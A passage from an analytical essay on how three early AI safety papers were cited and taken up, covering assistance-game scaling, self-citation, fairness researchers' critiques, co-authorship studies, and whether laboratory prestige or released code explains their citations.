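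Exact solutions required a huge amount of computation. The coordinator has to choose a rule that gives the human an action for every possible goal, so the number of options grows exponentially with the number of goals. With |A_H| human actions, |A_R| robot actions and |Θ| goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| options. Malik and colleagues avoided this growth by using the fact that the human has full information. Once the solver has a plan for the robot, it can calculate the human's best action for each goal and ignore all the other rules, which leaves only the robot's actions to choose from.

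They measured the difference on a cooking task with two ingredients, in which each player could prepare either ingredient or nothing.

| Possible recipes | Coordinator's options per turn | Time with the standard method | Time with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

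With a third ingredient, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, while the new one took five seconds. But a problem with six recipes is still tiny, and by 2018 preference learning had already worked on Atari games.

### AssistanceZero and the attempt to scale up

Laidlaw and colleagues set out to show that larger assistance games are solvable. In their version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant can both place and break blocks, but only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

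They first tried PPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, but the assistant learned to do almost nothing because blocks it placed by guessing were usually wrong and reduced its reward. Even after they adjusted the training, it contributed only 7% of the house.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's goal from choosing how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by simulating possible moves and their results. In an assistance game, those results depend on what the person wants and does next, so AssistanceZero also trains its network to predict the house the person is trying to build and the person's next action. It then uses those predictions to plan.

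Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and found that models of perfectly efficient builders predicted their actions poorly. They got better results by combining imitation of the recordings with some planning. They then compared the assistant with one trained to imitate a human expert, which corresponds to the first stage of training a chatbot.

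| Assistant | Share of the house it built | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 245 |
| Imitation of an expert | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove the others.

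These results answer the objection that assistance games work only with a handful of goals. They don't show that assistance games are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test a full version of RLHF. They reasonably explain that people would struggle to compare single actions in Minecraft, such as moving left or up. But the comparison with RLHF would matter a great deal to anyone training language models. For language models, the paper only proposes a setup in which one model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges whether the assistant completed it.

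A year later, Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still wrote that researchers largely consider assistance games intractable. They found a special class of these games that a robot can solve exactly with little computation, in which one well-chosen action reveals the person's goal.

In Lazarski and Fisac's example, a person wants a robot to build one of two block shapes. The person places a block at the side, which is the only correct move for the shape they want but one of two equally good moves for the other. If the robot initially assigns probability b to the shape the person wants, standard IRL can raise it to at most 2b/(1 + b) after that move. When b is 0.3, the result is 0.46, so the robot builds the wrong shape, and nothing the person does can prevent it. A robot that expects to be taught infers that someone who wanted the other shape would have made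 the other move, so it builds the right one. Lazarski and Fisac also present this as a safety result, because the person keeps control of the outcome.

### How many of the readers were new

Most of this later research has close personal ties to the original paper.

| Later work | Authors shared with the CIRL paper |
|---|---|
| *The Off-Switch Game* | All four |
| Fisac and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan |
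| Malik and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Dragan |
| Carroll and colleagues | Abbeel, Dragan |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Russell, Dragan |
| Lazarski and Fisac | None |
| Carey | None |
| *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* | None |
| *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* | None |

Five of the nine works share at least one author with the CIRL paper, and all five have authors at Berkeley. A sixth is by Lazarski and Fisac, who work at Princeton, but Fisac had written two of the other papers with members of the original group. The remaining three are about the off switch and respond mainly to the follow-up paper, so they are better evidence of an independent audience for the theory than for the 2016 paper.

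Self-citation matters more in a small field. If one laboratory writes 40 papers that cite its own earlier work, they account for 1% of that work's citations when the total is 4,000, but 40% when it is 100. Self-citation isn't improper. Malik and colleagues could hardly have sped up the solution of CIRL games without citing the paper that defined them, but their citation doesn't show that the paper reached a new audience.

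The usual test for self-citation, a shared author, can also miss close ties. Under that test, Lazarski and Fisac would count as independent readers, although Fisac learned the subject alongside the people who invented it. But ideas spread partly through researchers who change universities, and Lazarski was not part of the earlier collaboration.

These nine works are too few, and too close to CIRL in subject, to give a self-citation rate for the paper as a whole. A list compiled by Laidlaw and colleagues suggests a somewhat wider readership. It contains six studies of small assistance games, four of them later than the CIRL paper. Fisac, Malik and their colleagues wrote two of the four. Woodward, Finn and Hausman wrote the third in 2020, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the fourth in 2024. No CIRL author worked on either of these last two.

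## Whether fairness researchers took the papers up

Fairness research was becoming its own field when the bridge papers came out. Its two main conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), both began in 2018. Attendees studied how machine learning systems harm people, so some would be expected to cite *Concrete Problems*. At least a few did, but the best-documented response from the field is a critique.

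### Where accidents end and unfairness begins

In the introduction to *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, then say that they will discuss a different class of problem, accidents. Near the end they list six related topics (privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy) with a one-line question for each. For fairness, they ask how to make sure that systems don't discriminate, and they cite six works on it. They expect a "fruitful intersection" between these topics and their own but don't say where it might lie.

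"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where the designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. By that definition, a hiring program that rejects women against its designers' wishes is an accident, while a surveillance system that works as its owners hoped is not. A lot of fairness research concerns unintended harm, so the definition covers more of the field than the paper's closing list suggests.

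Some of the paper's examples are close to fairness research, such as a language model that produces offensive text but classifies it as acceptable with high confidence, and a speech recogniser that does badly on accented speech. Amodei and colleagues treat both as distribution shift, whereas a fairness researcher would probably start by asking whose accents were missing from the training data, and why.

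The other two main bridge papers were less useful to fairness researchers. Both are about learning a goal from human behaviour or choices, and neither has a method for handling conflicts between people's goals, where many questions of fairness start.

### Raji and Dobbe's critique

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, a short workshop paper, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested the original paper's categories against real failures. They wrote it at the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre. It went online in January 2024, but its newest references are from 2020, so they probably wrote most of it around then.

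They took three of the five problems, found real cases that seemed to fit each, and asked what had gone wrong. For safe exploration they chose two fatal car crashes. An Uber test vehicle hit a woman in Arizona in 2018, and a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016. Journalists concentrated on what the software had failed to detect, but federal investigators focused more on the people involved. Uber's test driver was looking at a phone. Managers could review their drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and the investigators blamed the company's poor safety culture. The Tesla driver could have overridden the system but had come to rely on it too much, and the car did not check his attention well. In both cases a safety feature existed, but people did not use it as its designers expected.

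Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' viewing records, and some subscribers sued. The harm came from a company's decision about data, not from anything an agent did to its surroundings, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without the legal threat. They also describe other harms that occur before a system makes any decision. Face recognition requires millions of photographs of faces, badly paid workers label disturbing material, and training uses a lot of energy.

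Raji and Dobbe use IBM's Watson as their example for scalable oversight. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version meant to recommend treatments. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe also describe a cancer drug that regulators approved in 2018 on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The centre had already given up on Watson by 2017, so this can't be the reason, but it does illustrate the system's difficulty in learning from a few cases. Raji and Dobbe conclude that some tasks don't suit machine learning. They think IBM's genetics product did better because genetic data are structured and consistently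 recorded.

They generally complain that safety research concentrates on what a developer controls, such as the reward and the training conditions, while real failures come from how companies, users and other people interact with a system. They want researchers to derive safety problems from actual cases, to study ordinary engineering mistakes, and to give the people affected a real chance to object.

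There is a good answer to much of this criticism of *Concrete Problems*. The paper set out to list open research problems in machine learning, and machine learning experiments can't make managers review their drivers. Its definition of an accident does include implementation errors, and its section on side effects does consider other people, describing the real aim as avoiding negative externalities, which are harms to others.

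The crashes are also rather poor examples of the safe exploration problem, since neither car was trying out risky actions to learn from them. Their software could not interpret what was ahead, which was a pedestrian away from a crossing in one case and the side of a white lorry that blended into the sky in the other. These failures are closer to distribution shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine. Software that detected its own uncertainty and slowed the car might have avoided both crashes without an attentive driver.

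This defence works less well for Netflix. If a company knowingly accepts a risk to its customers, the resulting harm is not an accident as *Concrete Problems* defines it. The paper lists privacy as a related topic but leaves the problem to others. Its five problems can be well chosen for machine learning and still be of limited use to someone who studies harms that companies choose. We can't tell how often real failures are of this kind from a handful of cases picked to match three categories.

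Raji and Dobbe call the list of problems "commonly cited" and treat it as the standard account of AI safety, so their citation is substantive, though far from an adoption of the agenda. Dobbe later made a similar complaint about the more recent International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

Meanwhile, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a successor to *Concrete Problems*, had moved safety research some way in the same direction by adding risks from the setting in which people deploy a system. It came out more than two years before Raji and Dobbe's paper went online, so it is poor evidence that their criticism had any effect. The related agendas it discusses all come from safety research.

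### Reference lists in two fairness papers

Raji was also the lead author of *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposes a procedure for companies to audit their own systems before release. It cites none of the three main bridge papers.

*Concrete Problems* would have been relevant in places. Raji and colleagues warn auditors about "distributional drift", which is essentially distribution shift, but they cite Joel Lehman's 2019 paper on AI safety and evolutionary computation instead, so they did draw on the safety literature. For safety in general, they rely on an older engineering tradition, including Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and a standard technique for listing the ways a product might fail.

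The audit procedure also allows for cancelling a project, an option that *Concrete Problems* does not discuss. Raji and colleagues work through two imaginary audits, one of a photo booth that detects smiles and one of a tool that predicts child abuse. They say the smile detector might need more varied training data, and the company might have to cancel the child abuse tool.

Raji may well have known of *Concrete Problems* even though the audit paper doesn't cite it. The audit paper appeared in January 2020, and Raji and Dobbe seem to have written their critique at about the same time. The citation may be missing because the audit paper's argument didn't need it.

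Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, do list *Concrete Problems* among their references. They criticise common definitions of fairness from the standpoint of consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. In one version of the theory, people should follow whichever set of rules leads to the best results. Card and Smith write this as choosing the policy π that maximises the expected value of

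v(s₁) + γ v(s₂) + γ² v(s₃) + …

Here v(s) is how good the world is in state s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. If γ is 0.9, a benefit ten steps later counts for about 35% as much as the same benefit now.

Card and Smith point out that reinforcement learning maximises the same kind of sum, with reward in place of moral value. They conclude that no version of v would be acceptable to everyone, because every action distributes harms and benefits unevenly. Amodei and colleagues worry that a designer will write down the wrong objective, and Card and Smith add that people may disagree about which one is right. The two papers therefore have a subject in common, whereas most fairness papers about, say, error rates in face recognition would not share one with *Concrete Problems*.

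One paper with the citation and one without it can't show how common either is among fairness researchers.

### Collaboration after 2020

The largest study of contact between the two fields, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, first released in December 2025, looked at who writes papers together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were about machine learning or language processing, and the rest included FAccT and AIES. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove those mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers.

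They labelled each paper by the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. A paper was pure safety if all its matching terms came from that list, and pure ethics if none did.

| Label | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 | 44.6% |
| Pure ethics | 2,959 | 45.9% |
| Mixed | 609 | 9.5% |

These labels are fairly crude. "Explainability" is a safety term, for example, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants might count as safety research. *Concrete Problems* also influenced the labels, because Roytburg and Miller drew safety terms from surveys that cover its five problems.

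They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% were within one field. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%.

A network of 1,882 links would give exactly these percentages if 882 joined two safety researchers, 682 joined two ethics researchers, and 318 joined one of each. If researchers in such a network were paired at random, only about half of the links would be within one field, so the preference for one's own field is strong. But this reconstruction leaves out people who work on both subjects, and they were 51% of the 4,564 authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either excluded them from the calculation or assigned each of them to one field. If they excluded them, the 83.1% describes only the researchers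 least likely to have links to the other field.

In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller also attribute more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers, but their results count authors rather than papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few people having many co-authors, and very little of it has to do with safety and ethics.

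Another of their tests asked how many pairs of authors a chain of at most five co-authorships could connect.

| Pair | Share connected |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| One from each field | 16.9% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |

If the field labels had been assigned at random, 21.5% of the pairs from different fields would have been connected, so the gap between the fields is real. But two ethics researchers were slightly less likely to be connected than a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Safety research looks more tightly connected than ethics research, which looks like a loose collection of small groups.

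Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citations, which they consider a noisy sign of influence, and they included no papers from before 2020. They found that safety and ethics researchers seldom collaborated in the years after the bridge papers came out. This makes heavy citation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because researchers can cite people they never write with.

### Different topics or separate readers

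Fairness researchers may have ignored the bridge papers because the topics were of no use to them, or because they did not read safety research. The first explanation makes no sense under the broadest definition of safety, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI as safety research and so includes fairness research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine this definition in *What Is AI Safety?* and argue that safety researchers and organisations often talk about their field in ways that conflict with it.

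In practice, safety and ethics papers differ in the risks they cover. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers. One author read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Unsafe exploration and tampering with an agent's reward appeared almost only in safety papers. Data collection without consent, the use of algorithms to manage workers, and people's inability to challenge automated decisions appeared almost only in ethics papers.

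Both safety and ethics researchers wrote about distribution shift. Safety researchers mostly asked how much worse a system performs on unfamiliar data, while ethics researchers often asked whether it stays fair. Of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, this one gave fairness researchers the best reason to cite the paper. It also had the most alternative sources, since uncertainty researchers soon had newer papers to cite and Raji and colleagues used Lehman's.

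The overlap may be growing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the abstracts of the two fields have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics, but they caution that AI writing tools may be making all abstracts sound alike. Even if the convergence is real, it is recent, so it is weak evidence of what fairness researchers were reading in 2018.

The evidence of separate reading habits is better on the safety side. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who presented their research at Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism and the study of existential risk. Its members keep it going through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research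 papers and prize competitions. A student could enter the field through a reading group on *Superintelligence*, find a job through its career advisers and follow new work on its forums without opening the FAccT proceedings. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes the related point that researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world of their own outside academia.

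However, this explains why safety researchers might not read fairness papers, not why fairness researchers might not read safety papers. Ahmed and colleagues did not study the ethics community in depth. The bridge papers were also the safety writing that outsiders could most easily find, because they were written for machine learning researchers.

Peer-reviewed safety research also looks much less closed than the forums. In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh placed work on existential risk under undesirable behaviour, their smallest category. They also grouped words that occur together in titles and abstracts. The largest of the four groups was about people, health and society, and included terms such as trust and accountability, so a fairness researcher would have found many familiar concerns in these papers. But the review excluded web forums, which are central to the community that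 Ahmed and colleagues describe. The two accounts are compatible because they cover largely different writing.

Fairness researchers' lack of interest in reward hacking, exploration and cooperative games probably owes more to differences of topic than to ignorance of the papers. The few whose views are on record had clearly read *Concrete Problems* closely, and Dobbe took his doctorate at Berkeley, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote their paper. But some who read safety papers also had a reason not to build on them. Roytburg and Miller describe a common objection in ethics research, that attention to remote catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI systems already harm. Someone who holds this view might agree with parts of *Concrete Problems* and still prefer to cite something else.

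A direct test would not be difficult, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have published their list of 1,770 ethics papers and somebody could search each one's references for the three titles.

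## Laboratory prestige as an explanation

Few fairness researchers read the bridge papers, but uncertainty researchers, roboticists and developers of language models did. One possible reason they did is that the papers came from Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley. Researchers may cite work from a famous laboratory more readily than similar work from an obscure one.

| Paper | Where the authors worked |
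|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Google Brain (three authors), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley (one each) |
| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* | OpenAI, DeepMind, Google Brain |
| *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Berkeley (all four authors) |

If prestige is the explanation, each paper has more citations than an identical paper from a little-known laboratory would have. No such identical paper exists, so the evidence has to come from comparisons among thousands of other papers. Most of these studies compare companies with universities, which makes them relevant to the first two papers but not to how much Berkeley's name adds to citations. OpenAI also fits the company category poorly, because it was a non-profit and only about six months old when *Concrete Problems* came out.

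### How much more often researchers cite company papers

Färber and Tampakis (2023), in *Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications*, sorted about 77,000 AI papers from 2012 onwards by whether the authors worked at universities, companies or both. Papers written entirely at companies averaged 83.6 citations, joint papers 70, and university papers about 17.

Much of this gap comes from Google, which produced roughly one in seven of the company papers but received most of their citations. The database counts DeepMind as part of Google. Without Google, the company average falls to 41.3, and without the three companies that published the most papers, it falls to 24.3.

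The gap also depends on a few highly cited papers. In a separate sample from five leading AI conferences, company papers averaged 80 citations and university papers 24, but both had a median of 5. Joint papers, which would include *Concrete Problems*, had a median of 8. If a company's name attracted citations by itself, it would probably help ordinary papers as well as famous ones.

In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and colleagues (2025) used the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 to examine who paid for the research rather than who employed the authors.

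| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Industry-funded papers had about twice the median citation count of papers with only public or non-profit funding, which in turn had more than four times the median of unfunded papers. Few people would cite a paper because the German Research Foundation had funded it, so funding itself, or the kind of team that wins it, probably accounts for a good part of the pattern.

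These differences are not adjusted for authors, topics or computing power. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, where two of the three bridge papers appeared. Gnewuch and colleagues overstate how much funding explains. They found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and concluded that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

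### What else a large laboratory has

Companies have advantages besides fame. They can afford more computing power, hold private data, hire researchers who are already well known, publicise their results and concentrate on popular topics. Any of these could raise a paper's citations even if no reader looked at the authors' affiliations.

Hiring is probably the most important factor. According to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, young and highly cited scholars from leading institutions are the most likely to move to industry, and their work tends to become less novel and less influential afterwards. If so, some of the companies' lead in citations comes from hiring researchers who were already highly cited.

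Topics matter too. Färber and Tampakis found that companies were especially active in computer vision, language processing and machine learning, which all benefited from the rise of deep learning. They also measured attention in news articles, blogs and social media, for the minority of papers with any such record. Company papers had an average score of about 29, compared with 12 for university papers, but the median was 3 for both. Publicity therefore seems to be distributed much like citations, with a few papers getting most of it. *Concrete Problems* got plenty of publicity because Google and OpenAI both announced it.

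Färber and Tampakis found no clear difference in electrical engineering between company papers, which averaged 7.4 citations, and university papers, which averaged 8.3. A company's name evidently doesn't attract extra citations in every field. Company papers' advantage in AI could come from computing power and data, which matter more there, or from the fame of particular laboratories.

The evidence that computing power attracts citations is weak. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) collected 13,921 papers from three language-processing conferences and recorded the graphics processors each paper reported using. Each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of the papers had 84% to 90% of the total reported computing capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjustment for year, conference and topic, a tenfold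 increase in capacity was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. Adding capacity to the statistical model increased the share of variation it explained by less than half a percentage point.

Fewer than 40% of the papers reported both the type and number of processors, and Chen and colleagues could measure only how powerful the hardware was, not how long it ran. Still, their results make it harder to attribute most of a fivefold gap in citations to computing power.

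We can largely rule out computing power as a direct cause of the citations to the three bridge papers. *Concrete Problems* has no experiments, the robot in the CIRL paper moved around a small grid, and Christiano and colleagues put the computing cost of an Atari game at $25. Computing power mattered later, when OpenAI applied the preference method to large language models, which gave many more people a reason to cite their 2017 paper.

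### One researcher with two employers

*I, Google* (Yue, 2023) comes closest to separating these causes. Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had worked for a university and a company at the same time, such as Joelle Pineau at McGill and Facebook. For each researcher, Yue compared the papers written with the university team to those written with the company team in the same year. This holds constant the researcher's talent, reputation and general interests. Yue also adjusted for the university and the co-authors' experience, and measured citations relative to the average for the field.

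| Comparison | Extra citations for company papers |
|---|---|
| All papers at leading AI conferences | 202% |
| Papers by researchers with both kinds of employer, before adjustment | 71% |
| Papers by the same researcher in the same year, after adjustment | 12% to 44% |

The last row gives a range because different statistical models produce different estimates. Even the highest estimate is less than half the original gap, so the gap mainly reflects who writes company papers.

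Suppose the 44% is entirely due to prestige. *Concrete Problems*, which has 3,661 citations, would then have received about 2,540 (3,661 divided by 1.44) if it had come from an unknown laboratory. Prestige would have added about 1,100 citations to a paper that would have been very well cited anyway. This estimate is rough, because an average over thousands of papers may not apply to such an unusual one. Yue also found that the company advantage grows towards the top of the citation range, with company involvement making a paper 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%.

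Yue attributes the remaining advantage to research resources, which Yue measured by the number of papers a company published in the same year. The advantage was larger at companies that published more. But those companies are also better known, so this measure can't separate resources from reputation. Google had one of the larger effects, at roughly 30%, though more than 20 companies, including Tencent and Baidu, contributed to the overall result.

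The study's design also cannot rule out that researchers take their most promising ideas to the company team. Yue considers this unlikely unless the company has something that makes those ideas worth more, but accepts that the estimate is a "conditional correlation", not a measured effect of company involvement. The study did not separately test the effect of the company's name or its publicity.

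Yue's opening example shows how hard it is to separate a laboratory's prestige from its resources. In 2015, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at Google released a preprint on distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. Researchers at Cornell had developed the idea nearly a decade earlier. A conference rejected the preprint and no journal published it, yet by May 2023 it had more than 14,000 citations on Google Scholar. Yue credits Google's data and computing power, which let the team show that the method worked at scale. But Hinton was already one of the most famous people in the field, and a reader could just as easily credit his name or Google's.

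### Citations compared with influence on later work

Prestige might also bring a paper citations without affecting what researchers do next. Chow and Poon studied this as students at the University of Hong Kong in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, using 399,881 AI articles and preprints from 2010 to 2021. For each paper's first five years, they counted its citations and calculated a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite the work without also citing its references, and low when they cite both.

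| Authors | Chance of being in the top tenth for citations | Chance of being in the top tenth for disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Universities and companies | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Companies only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

A paper with no special advantage would have a 10% chance in either column. Company papers therefore had about twice the usual chance of being highly cited but were slightly less likely than average to redirect later research. Chow and Poon adjusted the figures but don't list the adjustments in their article, and they describe the results only as associations.

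The index also depends on citing habits. When Ouyang and colleagues explained where RLHF came from, they cited Christiano and colleagues but none of the earlier researchers whose work the method built on. If enough authors do the same, the 2017 paper will look disruptive, though its basic idea was several years old.

Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, followed ideas instead of papers. From the abstracts of 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020, this team in Warsaw extracted short phrases and checked whether papers that cited a work also used its phrases. For each phrase and each group of authors they calculated

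sticking factor = (papers that use the phrase and cite a paper from the group that uses it) / (all papers that cite a paper from the group that uses it)

If 200 papers cite work from large technology companies that mentions "transfer learning", and 50 of those papers also mention the term, the sticking factor is 0.25.

Across all phrases, those from universities and large technology companies did not differ significantly in how likely they were to be repeated. But when the team compared only phrases that more than one group had used, the companies' phrases were the most likely to be repeated and the universities' the least. This is a better test of prestige than a raw citation count, because comparing the same phrase across groups keeps the topic roughly constant. The authors and the quality of the work still vary, so strong researchers at companies could also explain the result.

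Papers with authors from both universities and large companies had the most citations. Only 54% of them had never been cited within the data, compared with 61% of pure company papers and 65% of pure university papers. *Concrete Problems* would fall into the mixed group because of Google. OpenAI is not on the list of large companies, which Giziński and colleagues based on stock market value. Their method also treats different names for one idea, such as "reward hacking" and "specification gaming", as separate phrases.

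### Two papers with the same first author

Two robustness papers from the same year, both with Dan Hendrycks as first author, allow a small comparison within safety research. AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind, and the 2020 bibliographic database of safety papers included it. The other paper, on common corruptions and perturbations, had no DeepMind co-authors but four times as many citations. After the database's release, a critic objected that the second paper was missing. That paper would have been the most cited technical paper of 2019 on the list by a wide margin.

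This comparison resembles Yue's design on a very small scale. AugMix was cited less despite DeepMind's name, which is the reverse of what prestige would predict. A single pair can't refute the general pattern, though. Papers from the same year can be many months apart, and the more cited paper is a benchmark, which other researchers have to cite whenever they report results on it.

DeepMind's name affected which of the two papers the database recognised as safety research. The compilers had found papers mainly by asking safety organisations for lists of their work and searching the references of review articles. One compiler told a critic that the database was biased towards safety organisations but not towards large ones, since small organisations were more likely to answer emails. The critic accepted the distinction but thought that DeepMind still benefited a lot. The database covered most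 of DeepMind's work on adversarial examples but left out papers by Eric Wong, Jeremy Cohen and others on almost identical topics, even though some of the DeepMind papers were follow-ups to Wong's.

The critic, who admitted to being biased in favour of Hendrycks and another young researcher, argued more generally that because the compilers had to guess at researchers' motives, they might rely on an organisation's "branding". The critic expected that if a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had written little-noticed papers on verification, which means proving mathematically that a model will behave as intended, the database would have included them. The compiler thought this possible, partly because the institute would have explained the connection to safety, but said that the consistent solution would be to leave such papers out.

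Prestige can therefore distort the evidence on who read the bridge papers. If two nearly identical robustness papers cite a bridge paper, the one with a DeepMind author is likely to count as a citation from inside the safety community, and the one from a university as a citation from outside. The compilers agreed to add the papers the critic had named, but expected to remove them at the next review because the papers' motivation was too near-term.

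### Citations by organisation

The database's compilers also compared citations of papers from 2016 to 2020 across its 17 safety organisations. When several organisations had supported a paper, they divided its citations equally among them. If DeepMind and OpenAI share a paper with 1,000 citations, each gets 500, even if one did nearly all the work. The totals were so unequal that the compilers added an enlarged chart to make the smaller ones visible.

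The totals depend on how many papers an organisation wrote and on what subjects, so they are not simply a ranking by prestige. The compilers warned that papers on the edge of safety research, such as those on self-driving cars or interpretability, have wider audiences and can dominate the counts. An organisation with many such papers will look more influential than one that works only on the theory of advanced AI.

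The rule for dividing credit also works badly for the bridge papers. Google Brain is not one of the 17 organisations, so it receives no share of the citations to *Concrete Problems*, although half the authors worked there. OpenAI and DeepMind receive all the credit for the paper on human preferences. A prestige analysis based on these totals would leave out the most famous organisation named on either paper.

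### Different uptake from the same laboratory

The best way to test prestige as an explanation would be to compare papers from one laboratory, published at about the same time, and look for why some were cited much more than others. The laboratory's name can't explain those differences, because the papers all share it.

Berkeley is the clearest case. *Concrete Problems* and the CIRL paper both came out in June 2016 with Berkeley authors. The CIRL paper had more of them, including Stuart Russell and Pieter Abbeel, whose early papers on inverse reinforcement learning were among the most cited in CSET's reward learning clusters. Berkeley was also prominent in AI research, with over 53,000 citations in Färber and Tampakis's data for papers written since 2012, more than any other university and any company except Google. Yet much of the later work on CIRL came from the original authors and their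 collaborators. If a famous laboratory and famous authors were enough, the paper should have spread further.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also came partly from Berkeley that year. It had no author as prominent as Russell, but it offered a simple method that other researchers soon ran and tried to beat.

Abbeel co-wrote CIRL, Berkeley's own theory, but when he co-wrote PEBBLE, he and his co-authors built on the more practical preference method from OpenAI and DeepMind.

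DeepMind and OpenAI also produced the 2018 follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues, but Lambert calls the 2017 paper the primary reference for RLHF. The two papers came from the same laboratories, covered the same subject and shared half of their authors, so the difference is probably due to the 2017 paper being first.

Prestige is most likely to have mattered for *Concrete Problems*. Many researchers cite it to support the claim that a problem is worth studying, and a source from Google Brain and OpenAI lends that claim more authority than one from an unknown group. That authority would have been especially useful in 2016, when many machine learning researchers associated AI safety with speculation about superintelligence. Prestige matters less when researchers cite a method they use, because they can check whether it works and have to cite its source whoever wrote it.

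Even so, the same names did not help research on all five of the paper's problems equally. Distribution shift already had many researchers in 2016, as well as data and tests, and it still has the largest literature of the five. Side effects had few researchers, little data and few tests, and Google's name on the paper could not make up for that.

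## Released code as an explanation

Released code may also explain why researchers took up the bridge papers. A team that can download a working program can try the method within days and report how its own method compares, which requires a citation. Without the program, the team has to rebuild the method from the written description and may well choose a different method instead.

### Citations of papers with and without code

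Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, examined 55,377 papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences between 2021 and 2025. They used a language model to find each paper's code repository and then tried to download it. About 46% of the papers had code for training or testing a model, and these averaged more than twice as many citations as the rest. They present this as a correlation, not an effect. They also mention colleagues who refuse to compare their own methods with any paper that lacks code, which is one way releasing code could directly increase citations.

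Released code was rarer when the bridge papers came out. *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?* (Zhou, Brunke and Tao, 2023) found that the share of papers with code at major machine learning, robotics and control conferences at least doubled between 2016 and 2021. The most cited 1% of NeurIPS papers consistently had code over that period. A repository released in 2017 may therefore have stood out more than one released today.

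In software engineering, the difference is much smaller. *Publish or perish, but do not forget your software artifacts* (Heumüller, Nielebock and colleagues, 2020) studied 604 papers that described new software and appeared at a leading conference from 2007 to 2017. Of these, 289 gave a link to the software, but only 163 of the links still led to it in 2019. A randomly chosen paper with a link would have a higher citation score than a randomly chosen paper without one about 55% of the time. Papers whose software was still available had no significant advantage over the others.

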